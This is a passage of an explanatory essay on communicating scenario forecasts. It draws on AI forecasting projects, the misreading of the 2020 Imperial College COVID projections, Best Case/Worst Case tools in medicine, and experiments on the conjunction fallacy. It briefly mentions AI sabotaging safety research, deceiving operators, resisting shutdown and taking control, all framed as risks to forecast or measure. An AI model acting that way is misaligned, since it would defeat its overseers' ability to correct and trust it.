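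The method can easily make people overconfident. Simple multiplication assumes that the answers are independent within each scenario. But better reasoning might help AI both to write software and to run a laboratory, in which case the battery result partly repeats the evidence from the software result. If a yes on software raises the chance of a yes on batteries to 40%, 60% and 75% in the three scenarios, the probability of rapid progress ends at 40% instead of 53%, and moderate progress is still the most likely scenario. Somebody who added ten more questions about software would become very confident based on what is really one piece of evidence.

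A useful question also has very different probabilities in different scenarios. Whether AI companies will spend more next year is easy to score, but the answer is probably yes at any speed of AI progress, so it wouldn't help distinguish the scenarios. All three questions in the example are about speed and wouldn't help anyone tell a good rapid future from a bad one. For that, the cluster would need questions such as whether a company catches its own AI sabotaging safety research, or whether the United States and China agree on a way to check each other's largest training runs.

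### Workshops, surveys and underwriters

A two-day workshop in 2023 came close to the method Scoblic and Tetlock had in mind. Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a pause in AI development, named the project AI Pathways. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how suddenly AI improves and in whether companies and countries cooperate. Experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the twenty or so most important, the teams thought of policies that might help and turned them into forecasting questions.

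This produced conditional forecasts about policy, which the Dallas Fed chart and the government scenarios lack. For example, participants estimated that policies on AI hardware would change the chance of having more than ten leading developers in 2030 by 17 percentage points (51% against 68%). But only about 20 people took part, with five or six answering each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

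One group also wrote a detailed story to go with its scenario, in which governments agree to a lasting pause. The story correctly has OpenAI develop GPT-5 in mid-2025. It also has China at least five years behind and without a model as good as GPT-4, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. A reader who trusted the story because it was right about GPT-5 would have been badly wrong about China.

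In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, ran a separate project also called AI Pathways, which described two futures for 2035. In one, people forgo general agents and build powerful AI tools that stay under human direction. In the other, called d/acc, they spread power widely and favour technologies that help defenders. The project paired these futures with forecasting questions on Metaculus. Such questions are a good way to find out whether a hopeful scenario is becoming more realistic, and hopeful scenarios are scarcer than frightening ones. But the project's supporters would like both futures, so low probabilities for both would not show which bad or middling future to expect instead.

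A larger survey asked for opinions but not probabilities. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported what foreign policy experts expect by 2035. When asked who will be able to build the most advanced AI, 46% expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens, with few people in between. The Council concluded that the experts hold two incompatible views of the technology.

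That may be right, but the percentages don't prove it. The survey could show the same 46% and 54% if every respondent were nearly undecided and only leaned one way. A reader might also take 46% as the chance that AI stays concentrated, when it is the share of respondents who expect it to. The finding that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for better governance is even easier to misread. Someone who thinks an accident has only a 5% chance could agree, because the statement is about what would cause a change. The survey is good evidence that foreign policy experts disagree, but it can't help a minister decide how much to spend on each possibility.

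Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a method from insurers. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme sends insurers invented attacks and asks what they would lose. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the description includes the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues want the same for AI, in three steps:

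1. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened.
2. Underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the cycle starts again.

In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected annual loss is the rate times the average loss. With invented numbers, an AI-assisted attack on the financial system that happens on average once in 500 years and costs $200 billion has an expected cost of $400 million a year. The chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/500), or about 2%.

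Separating writers from underwriters is the best idea in the proposal, because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story are probably the wrong people to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to raise some fears and calm others, since a story that sounds terrifying in outline may look implausible once someone has to fill in every step.

The terrorism example is only a partial precedent, because the insurers estimate their losses from an attack they are told to assume. They don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, which is the harder half of the problem for AI. A story set on one street corner is also very unlikely to happen exactly as written, so underwriters would need to price the whole class of similar events without counting any of them twice. Since the writers only imagine disasters, a government would need another way to estimate the benefits.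 The proposal is a design with a mathematical model behind it, and nobody knows yet whether underwriters would agree with each other about AI.

### Few answers so far

These probabilities would deserve more trust if the forecasters had a record on similar questions. The best evidence of such a record comes from the Institute's 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. So there is no strong reason yet to prefer one group's lower estimates of AI risk to the other's higher ones.

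Early answers to the panel's questions suggest that its members underestimate how fast AI will improve. In the spring 2026 survey, the Institute asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so more than four-fifths of the improvement that experts expected over eight months came in less than three weeks.

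In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with AI's help in November 2026. This alone doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. By Bayes' rule, someone who had equally trusted a forecaster who said 50% and one who said 10% should now trust the first about five times as much on questions of this kind.

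The proof also shows that the scenarios will be hard to score. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems, which already looks out of date, but the scenario's description of household robots may still be accurate for 2030.

The Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which may make it easier to tell real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The average rose slightly for experts and about twice as much for superforecasters. Someone who followed only the most vocal commentators that spring would probably have expected a much bigger shift.

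Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so few people could afford a large cluster of questions for every scenario. Many more people could now afford one, so forecasters will soon have far more answers to learn from.

Conditional questions are harder to check, and Alexander lists them first among the remaining challenges. Every number in the first table of the Bayes example is a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a new battery material *if* progress is rapid. If progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will learn whether that number was right. The same problem makes the panel's most important figure, the 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, the hardest to check.

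## The Imperial College pandemic forecast that was taken for a retraction

Conditional forecasts are hard to check, and audiences can also mistake a new one for a retraction of an earlier one, as many did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, projected that about half a million people in Great Britain would die if nobody responded to the virus. Nine days later Ferguson told members of parliament that deaths would probably stay below 20,000, and several American news outlets wrongly reported that he had taken back his forecast. The lower figure was his forecast under the lockdown that the government had announced two days earlier.

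### Three futures for one virus

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted an influenza planning simulation for *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. The simulation places people in households, schools and workplaces that match census data. In the simulation, about a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third in chance encounters elsewhere.

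The death toll depends mostly on the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and on the share of infected people who die. The team put these at 2.4 and 0.9%. If nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus. Multiplying that by 0.9% and by about 65 million people gives roughly 470,000 deaths, and the full simulation gave 510,000. Neither figure includes the extra deaths that would occur if hospitals ran out of room.

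The team then simulated two kinds of response. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic but lets it run its course. The best version had people with symptoms stay at home, their households quarantine and the over-70s keep their distance for a few months. It halved the deaths, but patients would still have needed eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. *Suppression* pushes the reproduction number below 1, so that cases fall. It adds distancing by the whole population and, in the strictest version, closes schools and universities. Because the virus would return whenever people relaxed these measures, the simulation switched distancing and closures on when new intensive care cases passed a threshold and off when they fell to a quarter of it. Over two years, the strictest version led to between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths, depending on the threshold and the reproduction number,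 and distancing was in force 55% to 85% of the time. If schools stayed open, deaths could reach 120,000.

| What people do | Deaths | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | 16 March |
| Isolate the sick, quarantine their households and protect the over-70s for a few months | About 250,000 | 16 March |
| Also distance the whole population and close schools, on and off for two years | 5,600 to 48,000 | 16 March |
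| Obey the lockdown announced on 23 March | Probably no more than 20,000 | 25 March |

The reversal stories compared the first row with the last.

### A number that seemed to shrink

At a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing on 25 March 2020, Ferguson said deaths were "unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with what was effectively a lockdown, and credited the assessment to the report of 16 March (transcript in *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). New Scientist reported that deaths were "now unlikely to exceed 20,000". The word "now" is accurate if it refers to the lockdown, but it could also suggest that Ferguson had changed his mind.

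The next day, The Daily Wire ran the headline *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection*, and TheBlaze wrote in its headline that the scientist behind the "gold standard" model that predicted 500,000 UK deaths "admits he was off". The Washington Times (2020) called the testimony a "startling turnaround". At that day's White House briefing, Deborah Birx, the US government's coronavirus response coordinator, said that the British had adjusted their number: "So, half a million to 20,000." She wondered whether the modellers had missed a large group of people without symptoms or had "the transmission completely wrong".

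Ferguson replied on Twitter that evening, and the Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) quoted him. He wrote "Our lethality estimates remain unchanged", and explained that his evidence to parliament had assumed the measures then in place. Without those measures, he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths. The Daily Wire added his statement and a correction, admitting that its original headline had incorrectly suggested he had said his model was wrong.

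Some people who thought the forecast had been revised were not trying to discredit Ferguson. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2020) welcomed the lower figure as good news and gave the lockdown part of the credit. A commentator at Hot Air (2020) explained how the New Scientist piece had misled him, and then corrected himself. British coverage more often made clear that the lower figure depended on the lockdown. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reported that the health service should cope "now the country is in lockdown", perhaps because its readers were living under it. But when a health service chief announced on 28 March that the country was aiming for 20,000 deaths, Coburg (2020), in *New figure for projected coronavirus deaths exposes a government in total confusion*, contrasted that number with the very different figures that had driven policy for two weeks.

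The mistake was easier to make because Ferguson had revised his estimate of how fast the virus spread. He told the committee that it was spreading faster than expected and that the reproduction number was probably 3 or a little more. The Daily Wire reasoned that many more people must already have had the virus, so it must be less deadly. The Washington Times cited a University of Oxford study that suggested half the country might already have caught it, which Ferguson had told the committee did not fit the data. But in Report 9, faster spread leads to more deaths if there is no response, from 410,000 at a reproduction number of 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6.

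Reason's *No, British Epidemiologist Neil Ferguson Has Not 'Drastically Downgraded' His Worst-Case Projection* explained the two conditions clearly, but wrongly said that Ferguson had moved the expected peak in intensive care from late in the year to April. He and his colleagues had already projected both peaks, one about three weeks after strict measures began and another after people relaxed them in September.

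A single expectation that combines conditional forecasts can fall even if none of the forecasts changes. Suppose that on 16 March a forecaster thought the government equally likely to choose partial measures, with 250,000 deaths, or a lockdown, with 20,000. The expected death toll would be 135,000. Once the government announced a lockdown, it would fall to 20,000, although the forecaster had learned nothing new about the virus. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell this from a retraction. Newspapers made a similar mistake with AI 2027 when they compared its most likely year with a later median.

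### Where readers could find the good branch

Ferguson and his colleagues stated their conditions. They called the absence of any response "unlikely", wrote that people would probably change their behaviour without being told to, and labelled the worst curve on their charts "Do nothing". The think tank AIER was right that the researchers used this case as a benchmark for measuring policies and did not expect it to happen.

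But the Imperial College report made its hopeful forecast much harder to find than its grim ones. The summary warns of hundreds of thousands of deaths under mitigation but gives no death toll for suppression. The forecasts of 510,000 and 250,000 deaths appear in ordinary sentences, after "we would predict" and "we predict", while the suppression figures appear only in dense tables with column headings such as "PC_CI_HQ_SD". A journalist who read every sentence but skipped the tables would have seen the two high death tolls and not the low one, so it is not surprising that 20,000 looked new. The BMJ's article the next day, *Covid-19* (Mahase, 2020), led with 260,000 potential deaths.

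*Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) examines how the press read the report, using 111 British newspaper articles from January to March 2020. By late February, government modellers had calculated a worst case of about 520,000 deaths. Newspapers repeatedly reported projections of this size with little alarm, because they treated them as what could happen if everything went wrong. In mid-March, almost the same number became front-page news. By then Italy's hospitals were overflowing, the press was asking why Britain had not locked down, and Ferguson had presented his results to journalists just after the prime minister announced new measures.

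They also describe a real reversal, in which the government's modellers favoured a single managed wave until mid-March and then advised strict measures. The Daily Mail wrote that the new modelling had "forced the Government to U-turn dramatically", while the government's chief scientific adviser played down the change, calling the difference "semantic". That change of advice came on 16 March, ten days before other people wrongly announced a retraction. The research covers newspapers, not their readers, so it can't show how many people believed the announcement.

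The White House soon showed the two scenarios in a better format. On 31 March, according to Michigan Public (2020), Birx showed reporters a chart with a "blue mountain" of up to 2.2 million American deaths without countermeasures and a much lower curve with them. Showing both curves together made it clear that the lower one depended on what people did.

### Criticisms that hold up

The misreading doesn't make the report a good forecast in every respect.

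**The report gave single numbers for very uncertain quantities.** *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* criticises it for "incredible certitude". The team's 95% interval for the share of infected people who die ran from 0.4% to 1.4%, and scaling the 510,000 deaths by that interval gives about 230,000 to 790,000. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, by another group, gives a range for a similar worst case, 170,000 to 480,000 deaths around a central 350,000. The uncertainty mattered less for the advice, because the ranking of policies hardly changed when the Imperial team varied the fatality rate between 0.25% and 1%.

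**The baseline was unrealistic.** *The coronavirus response* questions the comparison between an epidemic with interventions and one without. Steven Riley, who co-wrote the Imperial report, had argued six days before its publication that people would cut their contacts anyway once hospitals filled up. Subtracting 20,000 deaths from 510,000 therefore exaggerates how many lives the lockdown saved.

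The team said openly that it had not considered the economic or ethical implications of the policies it modelled. It also left out mass testing and contact tracing, which Ferguson blamed on official advice that Britain lacked the capacity. He told the committee that up to half to two-thirds of the people dying of Covid-19 might have died by the end of the year anyway, which is relevant to weighing a policy's benefits against its harms.

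**Outsiders couldn't check the model at first.** *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* points out that Report 9 did not include the algorithm. Imperial later released files that reproduce the report's tables, along with a certificate from an independent check (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, *CovidSim Report 9*).

The most important error was to say that deaths were "unlikely to exceed" 20,000, which was too confident. Of the 20 combinations of threshold and reproduction number that the team simulated for the strictest policy, ten led to more than 20,000 deaths. All 20 assumed a reproduction number of 2.6 or less, and Ferguson had just raised his estimate to 3. In his defence, the real lockdown was stricter than any policy the team had simulated. On 5 April he was still expecting 7,000 to 20,000 deaths, according to Dawn's *UK coronavirus deaths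 could reach 7,000 to 20,000* (2020). By June he thought the total could reach 50,000, as The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported.

Critics in March accused Neil Ferguson of exaggerating, but the forecast that events could test, the one with a lockdown, turned out to be too low. Ferguson gave two reasons. According to Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*, he said that travellers from Italy and Spain had probably brought in 1,500 to 2,000 undetected infections in early March, so the epidemic was further along than he had thought. Infections were also doubling every three to four days, which multiplies them by three to five in a week. He told MPs that locking down a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half. The number of deaths therefore depended on when the lockdown began as well as on whether it happened, and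 the phrase "with a lockdown" didn't make that clear.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Suppose Britain had locked down and finished with 20,000 deaths. Many people would have concluded that the warning of 510,000 was absurd, and others that the lockdown had saved nearly half a million lives. The death toll alone would have supported neither conclusion. Someone might have been 50% confident that the virus would kill 510,000 people without a lockdown and 20,000 with one, and 50% confident that it would kill 20,000 either way. Both theories predict 20,000 deaths after a lockdown, so that toll should have left this person's confidence in each theory at 50%.

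It is unfair to call a warning wrong when the disaster didn't happen because people heeded it. But a forecaster whose warning was wrong can also say, after a quiet year, that it kept people safe. Sceptics are right to complain if no possible outcome would count against the warning.

People can check a forecast of a disaster that didn't happen by measuring something that would have been the same if it had. For the pandemic, this was the share of infected people who die. In June, blood tests suggested that about 8% of people in England had caught the virus, and Ferguson estimated up to 50,000 deaths for the whole country. At that fatality rate, infecting 81% of people would have killed about ten times as many, or roughly 500,000. The calculation is crude because it combines his highest estimate for the whole country with an infection rate for England only. Still, it is evidence about the forecast,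 and a much lower fatality rate would have shown that the warning was exaggerated.

Forecasts about AI will probably run into the same problem. Dario Amodei says that good choices can make the risk very small. If governments and companies make those choices and nothing terrible happens, his critics will call the warnings hype, just as people would have done with the forecast of 510,000 deaths. Epidemiologists can compare countries that acted early with countries that acted late, but AI forecasters have a harder job because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no comparison group. It is also easier to tell whether a country is in lockdown than whether it has "made good choices" about AI.

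So anyone who publishes a forecast like this should give a number for each scenario in the same sentence and define the condition clearly enough that outsiders can tell whether it has been met. They should also name in advance something measurable that would count against the warning even if the good scenario happens. For AI, this could be how often advanced systems deceive their operators or resist shutdown in realistic tests. If that rate stayed near zero as the systems became much more capable, the warning would look weaker, with or without strict rules. When the condition changes, the forecaster should say so before giving the new number. Ferguson could have told the committee: "We projected 510,000 deaths if nobody did anything and far fewer with a lockdown, and we now have the lockdown."

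## Best-case and worst-case conversations in medicine

Many people heard Ferguson's two death tolls nine days apart, whereas some surgeons now show patients the good and bad possible outcomes of each option together, on one sheet of paper. Margaret Schwarze, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues developed this method, called Best Case/Worst Case, for frail older patients deciding about major surgery. An operation might get such a patient home again or lead to a slow death on a ventilator, so an honest surgeon has to talk about both possibilities.

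*Best Case/Worst Case* (Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues, 2020) lists stories and a hand-drawn graphic as the essential elements. The surgeon draws a vertical line for each treatment, with the best case at the top and the worst at the bottom. The surgeon then tells a short story for each end and another for the most likely outcome, and marks where that outcome falls on the line.

### One conversation

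In an invented example, an 84-year-old man with heart failure and weak kidneys has a tumour that has almost blocked his bowel. He can have an operation or care that only aims to keep him comfortable.

| | Surgery | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | A week in intensive care and two months in a nursing home, then home with some help | Three months at home with little pain and plenty of visitors |
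| Most likely | Complications, a long hospital stay and a permanent move to a nursing home | A few weeks at home, sleeping more each day |
| Worst case | Dialysis and a ventilator, too groggy to talk to his family, then death in intensive care | Death in hospital within days, in pain that is hard to control |

The surgeon puts the mark for surgery well below the middle of its line and the mark for comfort care near the middle. She then asks what matters most to him. If he wants to die at home, she recommends comfort care. If he badly wants to meet a great-grandchild due in five months, she might recommend surgery, because only surgery gives him a real chance of living that long.

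The patient can see in the drawing that "you may go home" and "you may die in intensive care" are two ends of one line, so he has little reason to think the surgeon is contradicting herself. But the drawing shows little about probability. The American College of Surgeons' *Best Case/Worst Case Framework for Communicating Bad News* suggests that the most likely case helps patients put the others in context, but it does so only partly, because a surgeon could draw the same picture whether the worst case had a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

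### Do the conversations get better?

The early evidence consisted of opinions. In 2015 Kruser and colleagues reported that older adults and surgeons in focus groups thought the tool could help people weigh a difficult choice.

Schwarze's group then gave 17 surgeons at a hospital in Madison two hours of training and compared their conversations with patients before and after it. The 32 patients were aged 68 to 95, and each had a serious but nonemergency surgical problem. The researchers scored transcripts with OPTION 5, a 100-point scale on which an observer rates how far doctor and patient make the decision together. The median score rose from 41 to 74.

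Before training, the surgeons presented the problem together with an operation to fix it, then listed the individual risks of the procedure. Afterwards, they presented a choice between treatments and described what life might be like after each, including loss of independence. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they used phrases such as "ICU stay" and "death at home".

This is a large improvement, but NEJM Journal Watch called the pilot far too small. It also had no control group, so some of the gain could come from surgeons trying harder because they knew they were being recorded. Surgeons score higher on OPTION 5 for discussing alternatives, which is what the training teaches. Some surgeons didn't need the training, since a quarter of the conversations before it scored 66 or more. A quarter of those afterwards still scored 60 or less.

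### Do patients decide differently?

A better conversation might not change what patients choose or how they fare. *Best Case/Worst Case* (Haug, Buffington and colleagues, 2022) sets out the protocol for the best test so far, a trial in patients with failing kidneys. The researchers randomly chose which kidney specialists would get the training. The patients were 60 or older and in poor health. One way to qualify was if the specialist would not be surprised by the patient's death within a year.

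According to the trial's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2020), doctors in usual care rarely mention the option of no dialysis. If that is right, the tool could affect decisions just by adding a second line to the page for that option. The main outcome is whether patients see a palliative care team (specialists in comfort and quality of life) within 12 months. This measures a change in treatment, which is an improvement only if patients wanted the consultations, so the secondary measures of quality of life matter too. *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices*, another copy of the entry, lists 407 participants and a completion date of February 2026. No results appear to have been published yet.

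### A forecast that changes every day

Surgeons usually operate on badly injured people in an emergency, with no time for a long discussion, so the intensive care version follows the patient from day to day. Each morning the team notes any major event, tells the best-case and worst-case stories again, and updates a chart near the bed, on which a star marks the best case. The star may move down if the patient gets pneumonia, and it stays where it was if nothing important happens. Staff explain the chart to families by saying "Here's what we are hoping for" and "Here's what we are worried about".

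In a pilot at two trauma centres, surgeons told Zimmermann, Zelenski and colleagues that the tool was useful for families but tedious to fit into their rounds (*Best case/worst case for the trauma ICU*, 2021). In a larger study, Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues trained more than 200 senior doctors at eight trauma centres. They estimate that the tool reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients, or 73% (*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, 2025).

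Staff said that families understood sooner how ill the patient was. One nurse explained that a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) shocked relatives less when the chart had mentioned it every day as a possibility. An attending doctor said that families get upset when one person is overly optimistic and the next overly pessimistic, and that the chart gave everyone the same story. The researchers relied on staff reports because they had no access to the families' own experience.

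Some of the problems bear directly on forecasts with two extremes:

- Some clinicians took "best" as a value judgement and wrote that the best case was for the family to choose comfort care. The trainers had to explain that it means the most favourable plausible result of the treatment the patient is getting.
- Others feared that families would treat a written best case as a promise and hold the hospital to it.
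- Clinicians also worried that a worst case would needlessly frighten the families of patients who were doing well.

The tool took one or two minutes per patient, but staff saw it as an extra task and skipped it on busy days. One doctor cancelled it on a day with 21 patients. After 12 months, seven of the eight centres had stopped using the chart, although four of those seven said staff still talked to families in terms of best and worst cases.

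This work was part of a randomised trial in which centres started using the tool in a random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* lists its aims as better communication, less moral distress among staff and shorter stays in intensive care. Planned enrolment was about 4,500 patients and 1,500 relatives. A shorter stay will be hard to interpret, since it could mean a faster recovery or an earlier decision to stop treatment. The trial has closed to new patients, and its effect on families is still unknown.

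### Three scenarios for life expectancy

Belinda Kiely, Martin Stockler and colleagues at the University of Sydney developed a more numerical method for people with advanced cancer who ask how long they have to live. The oncologist estimates the median survival of a group of similar patients and multiplies it to get three ranges. Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2024) apply the method to a median of 12 months in a correction to an earlier paper.

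| Scenario | Rule | Median of 12 months | Share of patients on a simple curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Less than a quarter of the median | Under 3 months | 16% |
| Most likely | Half to double the median | 6 to 24 months | 46% |
| Best case | Three times the median or more | 36 months or more | 12.5% |

The last column assumes that the risk of death stays constant over time. The share of patients still alive after *t* months is then 0.5^(*t*/12). After 3 months it is 0.5^0.25, or 84%, so 16% have died. After 36 months it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* compares a curve of this type with the actual survival of 102 patients with incurable cancer.

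The scenarios are meant to cover the shortest 10% of survival times, the middle 50% and the longest 10%, according to *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*. The simple curve comes fairly close to that. Either way, more than a quarter of patients fall in the gaps between the ranges, for example by living for four months or for thirty. About half live for a shorter or longer time than the "most likely" range, which the label doesn't make obvious. The three scenarios therefore don't describe the full distribution of outcomes, but they give a patient much more information than a median of "twelve months", which hides the fact that a few people live for three years or longer.

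The ranges are also less sensitive to a wrong estimate than one might expect. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022) tested the method with 33 oncologists and 222 patients. The oncologists' median estimate was 12 months, but the median patient lived for 9. If a patient hears the ranges for 12 months when the true median is 9, the chance of living 6 to 24 months is still about 47% on the simple curve. The chance of dying within 3 months rises from 16% to 21%, and the chance of living for 36 months falls by half, to 6%. An overestimate of this size therefore misleads patients mostly about the best case.

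The three scenarios were helpful, agreed 91% of patients, 91% of family members and 84% of other healthcare staff. For 77% of patients, the news was the same as or better than they had expected. The study had no group that heard only a median, but Kiely and colleagues had earlier asked people with experience of cancer to compare the two formats for an imaginary patient, and most preferred the three scenarios. Preference is weaker evidence for a format than understanding, because a patient might like the three scenarios mainly because one of them is hopeful.

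### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI forecasts is to group the stories by option. *AI 2027* partly does this, since its two endings follow from a committee's decision to race or to slow down. But it gives each choice only one ending, so readers could conclude that racing means death and slowing down means survival. Best Case/Worst Case would also require a story in which racing goes well and one in which slowing down goes badly. The AI Futures Project's later plan comes closer to this, because it gives a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the deal happens.

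The daily chart could also be a model for publishing changes to a forecast. When the star moves, the family can see its old position and the event that moved it. If *AI 2027* had come with a public chart like this, with modes and medians marked separately, newspapers would have found it harder to compare an old mode with a new median.

The marker for the most likely outcome works well when outcomes cluster around one point, but not when a forecast has two peaks. In the worked example at the start, the most likely outcome was "extremely good", at 45%, so the mark would go at the very top of the line and would not show that the bottom had a 30% chance. For a forecast like this, the forecaster should write a probability at each end of the line instead.

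The Sydney group's format could suit forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but its multipliers could not. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about five years away, so the constant-risk curve would put only 3% or 4% of the probability after 2050, while his own forecast put more than 10% there. Oncologists can check their multipliers against the survival of past patients, and surgeons have usually seen operations go both well and badly. Nobody has seen the best or worst outcome of advanced AI, so the stories rest on argument, and experts disagree even about which one is most likely.

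The choice is also different because a surgeon's patient can say what he values and is the one who lives or dies with the result. With AI, someone whose illness might be curable in ten years and a healthy parent of small children could read the same chart and reasonably want opposite policies, so no recommendation would suit both. What happens to a country that slows down AI also depends on whether its rivals do the same, whereas the danger of a patient's operation doesn't depend on whether other patients refuse surgery.

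None of these studies tested forecasts about society. Their patients also had a doctor or nurse who could notice and correct a misunderstanding, whereas readers of a published chart don't have that help. The nearest equivalent for a minister would be an adviser who goes through the options in person and updates the drawing as events happen. Since seven of eight hospitals stopped using a chart that took one or two minutes per patient, this work would probably have to be a defined part of someone's job.

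## Experiments on how readers take stories, probabilities and conflicting messages

Most cancer patients who saw three scenarios for their survival liked the format, but people can like a format and still misunderstand it. Psychologists have tested understanding more directly in controlled experiments with stories, percentages and conflicting evidence, mostly about weather, elections and health. Of the experiments described here, only Hoes and Gilardi's work on AI headlines used forecasts about AI, so how well the other findings apply to AI forecasts is partly a guess.

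### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. An added detail can't raise a probability, but the second group's estimate was more than three times as high as the first's. Two similar problems had the same result.

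| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations end: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

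Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how naturally an outcome follows from a cause than how likely both are to happen. The first judgement is often high, which raises the second.

This is the most relevant experiment for a story like *AI 2027*. Many participants used scenarios in their work, and the question was about an unlikely crisis between great powers. Each person saw only one version, just as most readers see only one published story. But the added detail was a single clause, so the experiment can't show whether a long story with dozens of details has a larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman also chose problems that would produce errors, and warned that their results don't show how common such errors are.

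In one experiment, 260 students chose one of three sequences of die rolls to bet on, and about half of them could really win $25. One sequence was the same as another with an extra roll added at the start, so it had to be less likely than the shorter one. Yet 65% of those playing for money and 62% of the others chose it, so the chance to win money did not reduce the error. An explanation helped more. When another 88 students read the argument for the shorter sequence next to a plausible argument for the longer one, 76% picked the correct argument.

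Changing the question also helped. Other students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. An answer is wrong if the second number is higher.

| How the question was asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating what percentage were over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
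| As a number out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

An AI scenario could use the same format. In the four-step takeover story from the first section, companies automate AI research in 60 of 100 futures. Governments fail to agree on limits in 42 of those 60, the AI pursues unintended goals in 21 of those 42, and it takes control in about 8 of those 21. Readers can then see that each added step makes the whole story less likely.

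The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that frequencies could make many such biases disappear. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but much less so to his attempt to discredit the original findings. The table suggests that frequencies reduce the error a lot but don't remove it. A hundred men also differ from a hundred futures, because the men exist and a reader can picture counting them.

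Tversky and Kahneman describe another bias that matters for hopeful forecasts. People overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A plan for safe AI with ten steps, each 95% likely to work given that the earlier ones did, has about a 60% chance of succeeding. The other 40% is divided among ten possible failures, each with at most a 5% chance, so a reader who considers them one at a time could dismiss them all.

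### Experts who imagine every future

Philip Tetlock found that writing several stories instead of one creates a different problem. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he described exercises in which specialists judged possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, and then imagined in detail how those futures could come about. Each future then seemed likelier to them, so their probabilities for futures that excluded one another added up to more than 100%. The exercises affected "foxes", who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, although foxes were the better forecasters overall.

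Suppose an expert puts the chance of a good future with AI at 45%, a middling one at 25% and a catastrophe at 30%. Three detailed stories then raise these estimates to 55%, 35% and 40%, which add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives 42%, 27% and 31%, close to the original estimates, so anyone who writes down all three can easily fix the error.

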